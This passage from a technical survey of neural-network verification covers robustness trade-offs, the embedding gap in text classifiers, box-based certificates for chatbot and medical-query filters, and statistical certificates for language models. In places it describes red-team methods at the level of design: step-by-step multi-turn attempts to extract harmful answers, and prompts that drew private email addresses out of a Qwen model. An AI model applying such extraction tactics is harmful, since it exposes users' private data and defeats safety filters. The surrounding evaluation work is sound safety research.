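Robustness may also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that it does in a task with two classes, −1 and 1. The first number in each input equals the class 95% of the time. Each of the d other numbers is a weak hint, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1. If η is 3/√d, averaging the hints gives more than 99% accuracy. With 10,000 hints, η is 0.03, and an attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can make all the hints favor the wrong class.

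Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier that is right 99% of the time without the attack can be right at most 19% of the time under it, and for one that is right 96% of the time, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

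*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* replies that the classes in this task are not separated. The same list of numbers can come from either class, so there is no label rule h with which to state the requirement f(x) = h(x). The theorem is relevant to tasks in which the input leaves the class uncertain, such as predicting from a scan whether a disease will return. It does not show that robustness must reduce accuracy on a legal set with fixed and well-separated classes. Gaussian classes always overlap, so the same objection applies to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), which proves that a similar trade-off persists with unlimited data.

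In practice, robust models still lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models trained to resist attacks with ordinary ones. Its table includes only the robust models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean difference in accuracy on unaltered images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 |
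| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered images. The robust models date from 2018 to 2024. Some had extra training data, which may make the loss of accuracy on unaltered images look smaller than it is.

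These differences do not show that the loss is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* attributes the loss to current training methods, and found that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, often improved both kinds of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of the method that was most robust without it from 48.6% to 52.3% under attack, and from 84.5% to 84.7% on unaltered images. But part of the shortfall under attack may be impossible to remove, because some balls of radius 8/255 seem to contain images whose correct class differs from that of the image at the center.

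## Specifying legal inputs for text

A change of 1/255 in one pixel never alters what a photograph shows, but no edit to text is reliably harmless. The smallest edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and adding one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "pain when straightening knee" becomes "no pain when straightening knee". Two questions can also mean the same thing but share almost no words, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" Counting the letters or words that differ is therefore a poor way to decide which sentences belong to the same class.

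Neural networks calculate with numbers, so a text classifier has two parts. The first is an embedding, a function E that turns each sentence s into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. It is usually a trained network, and its developers try to make it place sentences with similar meanings close together. The second part, f, assigns a class to each point. The requirement is then:

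for every s in L, f(E(s)) = h(s).

Verifiers usually analyse only f, so the user has to describe the legal sentences as a region of points.

### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between meaningful inputs and the lists of numbers that a network receives. In their example, the program stores an input's two possible values, "yes" and "no", as 0.0 and 1.0. The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1". Each "or" can double the number of cases a verifier has to consider, so 20 yes/no inputs could produce about a million cases. Users therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead, which also permits values such as 0.005 and 0.97 that mean nothing in the program.

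As with the enlarged regions for rotated images, a proof for the whole range is still valid, but a counterexample such as x = 0.005 may be an input the network will never receive.

The gap is wider for sentences. Nobody can list all the points in the embedding space that correspond to a sentence, or reliably turn an arbitrary point back into one. A counterexample in this space is just a list of numbers, so a person can't look at it and judge whether it matters, as they could with an image. The embedding may also place two sentences with different meanings close together, so a region drawn around one class can include sentences from another.

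To reach a conclusion about sentences, the user has to prove that f is right throughout a region and that the embedding E maps every legal sentence into that region. The second proof requires reasoning about E, which is often much larger than f. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle is so far the only specification language that lets users include the embedding in the specification.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much the gap matters for norm balls, using two sets of English sentences. The first, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences, and a classifier must recognise the half that ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer such questions truthfully. The second has 2,917 queries, and the classifier must pick out the 1,417 medical ones so that a chatbot can avoid giving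 medical advice.

The classifier takes 30 numbers for each sentence. Casadio and colleagues drew an L∞ ball around every training sentence in the class to be recognised, then used ERAN, an early verifier, to try to prove that the classifier assigns that class to every point in each ball. They also generated altered versions of the training sentences, most of them with misspellings or small grammatical changes, and counted how many fell inside the balls.

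| Radius ε | Chatbot questions: balls proved | Altered sentences inside | Medical queries: balls proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |

The "inside" columns count all the balls, whether or not ERAN proved them. At the smaller radius, the medical balls contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. A report of "97.9% verified" would be true of those balls but would cover almost no text beyond the training sentences.

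### From a sentence to a box

Casadio and colleagues therefore built each region from sentences instead of a fixed distance. The method has five steps:

1. Take a training sentence from the class to be recognised, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate 16 variants of it. Five have a typing error ("Are you a ronot?"), six have a change to a word or the word order, and five are paraphrases by Vicuna, a chatbot released in 2023.
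3. Embed the original and its variants, which gives up to 17 points.
4. Find the smallest and largest value of each of the 30 numbers. These limits define a hyper-rectangle, or box, that contains all the points.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the required class everywhere in the box.

The convex hull, the smallest region with no dents that contains the sentences, would leave out much of the box's empty space. However, the number of steps needed to compute it grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, or about 10^18 steps for 17 points in 30 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead made the boxes smaller by rotating the axes to match the directions in which the sentences vary most. Even so, a 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners and contains only 17 known sentences.

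Boxes built this way are easier to verify than balls of similar volume. For an ordinary medical classifier, Marabou, a more precise verifier than ERAN, verified 62% of the boxes built from paraphrases and 38% of the balls of radius 0.05. The boxes' advantage in coverage was less consistent. For chatbot questions, boxes built from word changes contained 48% of a larger set of altered sentences, while the balls contained 38%. For medical queries, the boxes contained 28.7% and the balls 28.5%.

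A version of this method became safeNLP, a benchmark in the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 it supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,054 different specifications. All of its problems concern one network with about 4,000 parameters, and the time limit averages 20 seconds per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 209 main-track problems. About 200 of these came from image benchmarks, so it must have settled roughly 1,070 or more of the safeNLP problems, by proof or counterexample. For a classifier this small, choosing which inputs to put in the box is now harder than verifying the classifier on them.

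### What the proved boxes contain

In their main case study, Casadio and colleagues trained the classifiers on the worst points they could find in the boxes and then ran Marabou. They also discarded variants whose embeddings pointed in too different a direction from the original's. These are the results for the best embedding they tried:

| | Chatbot questions | Medical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 3,400 | 989 |
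| Boxes proved | 21.9% | 73.5% |
| Variants of the class inside proved boxes | 9,530 of 44,013 (21.7%) | 10,964 of 15,530 (70.6%) |
| Variants of other sentences inside proved boxes | 101 of 40,270 (0.25%) | 0 of 12,709 |

Casadio and colleagues present the third row as a measure of how well the proofs extend to unseen sentences. That seems too generous, because their definitions suggest that the row counts the variants generated to build the boxes, including dissimilar ones that were later discarded. A box always contains the points used to build it, so the share of variants inside proved boxes should be close to the share of boxes proved, and it is for both datasets. The 48% for word-change boxes is better evidence about new wording, since those boxes used only six variants per sentence and the test set had many more, including other kinds of change. But that figure counts all the boxes,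 and Marabou proved at most 45% of them. Every altered sentence also started from a training sentence, so none of these figures estimates how many real users' questions would fall inside the boxes.

The last row is more encouraging, since the 101 variants from the other class fell into just 3 of the 3,400 chatbot boxes. The zero for medical queries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12,709 variants come from about 1,050 original sentences and variants of one sentence tend to land near each other. Counting only the originals raises the upper bound from the 3/n rule from 0.02% to about 0.3%.

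Some sentences in the boxes may have changed class without appearing in that row. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases of chatbot questions. One judged that 20% no longer belonged to the original class, and the other judged that 24% didn't. With five paraphrases per question, roughly 70% of the boxes would contain at least one such sentence if errors at that rate were spread evenly. Casadio and colleagues discarded about a third of these paraphrases as too dissimilar, which may have removed many of the bad ones. But their similarity test used the embedding, so it can't detect a change of meaning that the embedding doesn't capture.

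If a proved box contains a sentence that has changed class, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get that sentence wrong, as with the oversized balls on MNIST. Here the mistake is mild, since the chatbot would only say it is a machine when nobody had asked. In a filter that certifies sentences as safe, the same mistake could let a dangerous request through.

The label rule is also unsettled. The two people had low agreement on whether a variant kept its class, with a coefficient of 0.29, where 1 means full agreement. In the dataset, "are robot you you a" is in the other class because it is ungrammatical, yet step 2 scrambles the words of real questions on the assumption that their class stays the same. A specification for text should state whether garbled sentences are legal and which class they belong to.

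Training on the boxes raised the share of chatbot questions that the classifier recognised from 91% to 99%, but lowered the share of its alarms that were correct from 96% to 85%. Casadio and colleagues accept more false alarms because they want to put the small classifier in front of a large language model. The classifier would send sensitive questions to a system with fixed rules, and the language model would answer the rest. The proof would guarantee that the classifier catches every question whose embedding lands in a proved box. No proof covers the embedding network, so a question with a new misspelling may still land outside every box.

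### When no single answer is correct

Large language models generate text instead of choosing from a list of classes, and their legal inputs are easier to define than a classifier's. The model accepts any string up to a length limit, and its developers expect people to type anything. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it accepts about 10^4814 different full-length inputs. As with the software libraries that Anthropic verified, nobody has to decide which of these inputs are realistic.

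The label rule is the hard part. Thousands of different replies to "How long will I be contagious?" could be right, and thousands more could be wrong or dangerous. We can replace the correct class h(x) with a set A(x) of acceptable responses to the prompt x. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good response once and a bad one the next time. If M(x) is the model's random response, a strict requirement is:

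for every x in L, P(M(x) is in A(x)) ≥ q,

where q is a probability close to 1. Someone still has to define A(x). For a narrow property, such as "the response contains no private email address", a program may be able to check it. For "the advice is safe", a person or another model has to judge, and the guarantee then depends on that judge.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that checks one prompt at a time. It needs access to the model's weights and calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a response breaks a given rule. It identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling responses, using the same amount of computation. These limits remove the uncertainty about the model's random choices, but a result for one prompt doesn't cover a reworded version of it.

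### Certificates over sets of prompts

To cover many prompts, researchers usually replace "for every x" with an average over a stated distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying such distributions. The user supplies a graph whose nodes are facts, objects or questions and whose links show which ones belong together. A program randomly samples parts of the graph and inserts them into sentence templates to make prompts. The prompts are independent draws from one distribution, as the statistical guarantee requires.

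One of their examples concerns conversations in which a user tries to obtain harmful information step by step. Each node in a graph is a question that invites a harmful answer, and links join questions with related meanings. A conversation is a random path through the graph that repeats no question. A graph of 100 questions with five neighbours each gives up to 32,000 five-turn conversations. The model passes a conversation if none of its answers is harmful, and the certificate bounds the probability that the model fails a random conversation.

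The bound comes from the number of prompts N and the number of acceptable results k, through a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson interval. When all N results are the same, a 95% interval leaves about 3.7/N for the opposite result. (This is a little wider than 3/N because the interval has both an upper and a lower limit.)

Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method to driving decisions made by Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. They found that it gives a safe response at most 10% of the time for right turns in rainy weather. They also studied a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 on prompts designed to extract private email addresses. They sampled the prompts at random and used *BEAVER* to analyse the possible responses to each one. They found, with 95% confidence, that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

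Both results show that a model fails often, which takes far less evidence than showing that it rarely fails. A run of 36 unsafe responses would be enough to bound the share of safe responses at 10%. Certifying that at least 99.9% of responses are acceptable would take about 3,700 prompts without a failure.

Such a certificate also applies only to the distribution the user specified. Rewording the templates or adding nodes creates a new distribution, which the old bound doesn't cover. In the driving tests, other software turns descriptions into pictures, so someone should check that the pictures match the descriptions, as with the image generators discussed earlier. Even if a model does well on average, an attacker can search for the few prompts on which it fails. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this because they consider some local failures inevitable in such a large input space.

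A reader of a Lumos program can still see which questions, links and templates it includes, whereas an ordinary test set leaves its source implicit. Chaudhary and other researchers had already used similar certificates for fairness, reading comprehension and AI agents' choice of software tools.

### The largest language model with a deterministic proof

No one appears to have published a deterministic proof about how a whole language model, even one as small as GPT-2, responds to every input in a set. The survey by Casadio and colleagues lists such proofs only for text classifiers, the largest of which are transformers with about a million parameters. DeepT, a verifier from 2021, certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Researchers have used randomized smoothing to certify models with about a billion parameters, but those certificates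 have a small chance of being wrong.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) start from a sentence and a list of synonyms for each word. Six options for each of 12 words give about two billion sentences, too many to check individually, so they enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex region and combine the regions. A verifier can propagate this combined set through the layers of a language model, but the bounds it computes on the output often become too loose to prove anything useful.

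Size alone is probably not the obstacle, since the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, is slightly smaller than VGG-16, an image classifier that α,β-CROWN has proved properties of. But some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Swapping in a synonym changes many numbers at once, and a language model's attention layers then mix information from different words.

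Ladner and Althoff therefore verified one layer at a time. They bounded the difference between a layer of the model and a simpler stand-in that researchers use to interpret it, so their proofs don't establish whether the model's answers are acceptable. The input set for each layer came from sample sentences, and nobody has proved that it contains everything the earlier layers can produce. Ladner and Althoff hope to chain the layers by showing that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's input set. In their example from the middle of GPT-2, the sets were about five times too small.

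If a language model must predict the same next word after every synonym substitution, even a perfect verifier might often report a counterexample. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the sentences. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because several next words can be right and a dictionary synonym doesn't always fit the context. That requirement would therefore be too strict, and a better specification would have to define which changes in the response are acceptable.
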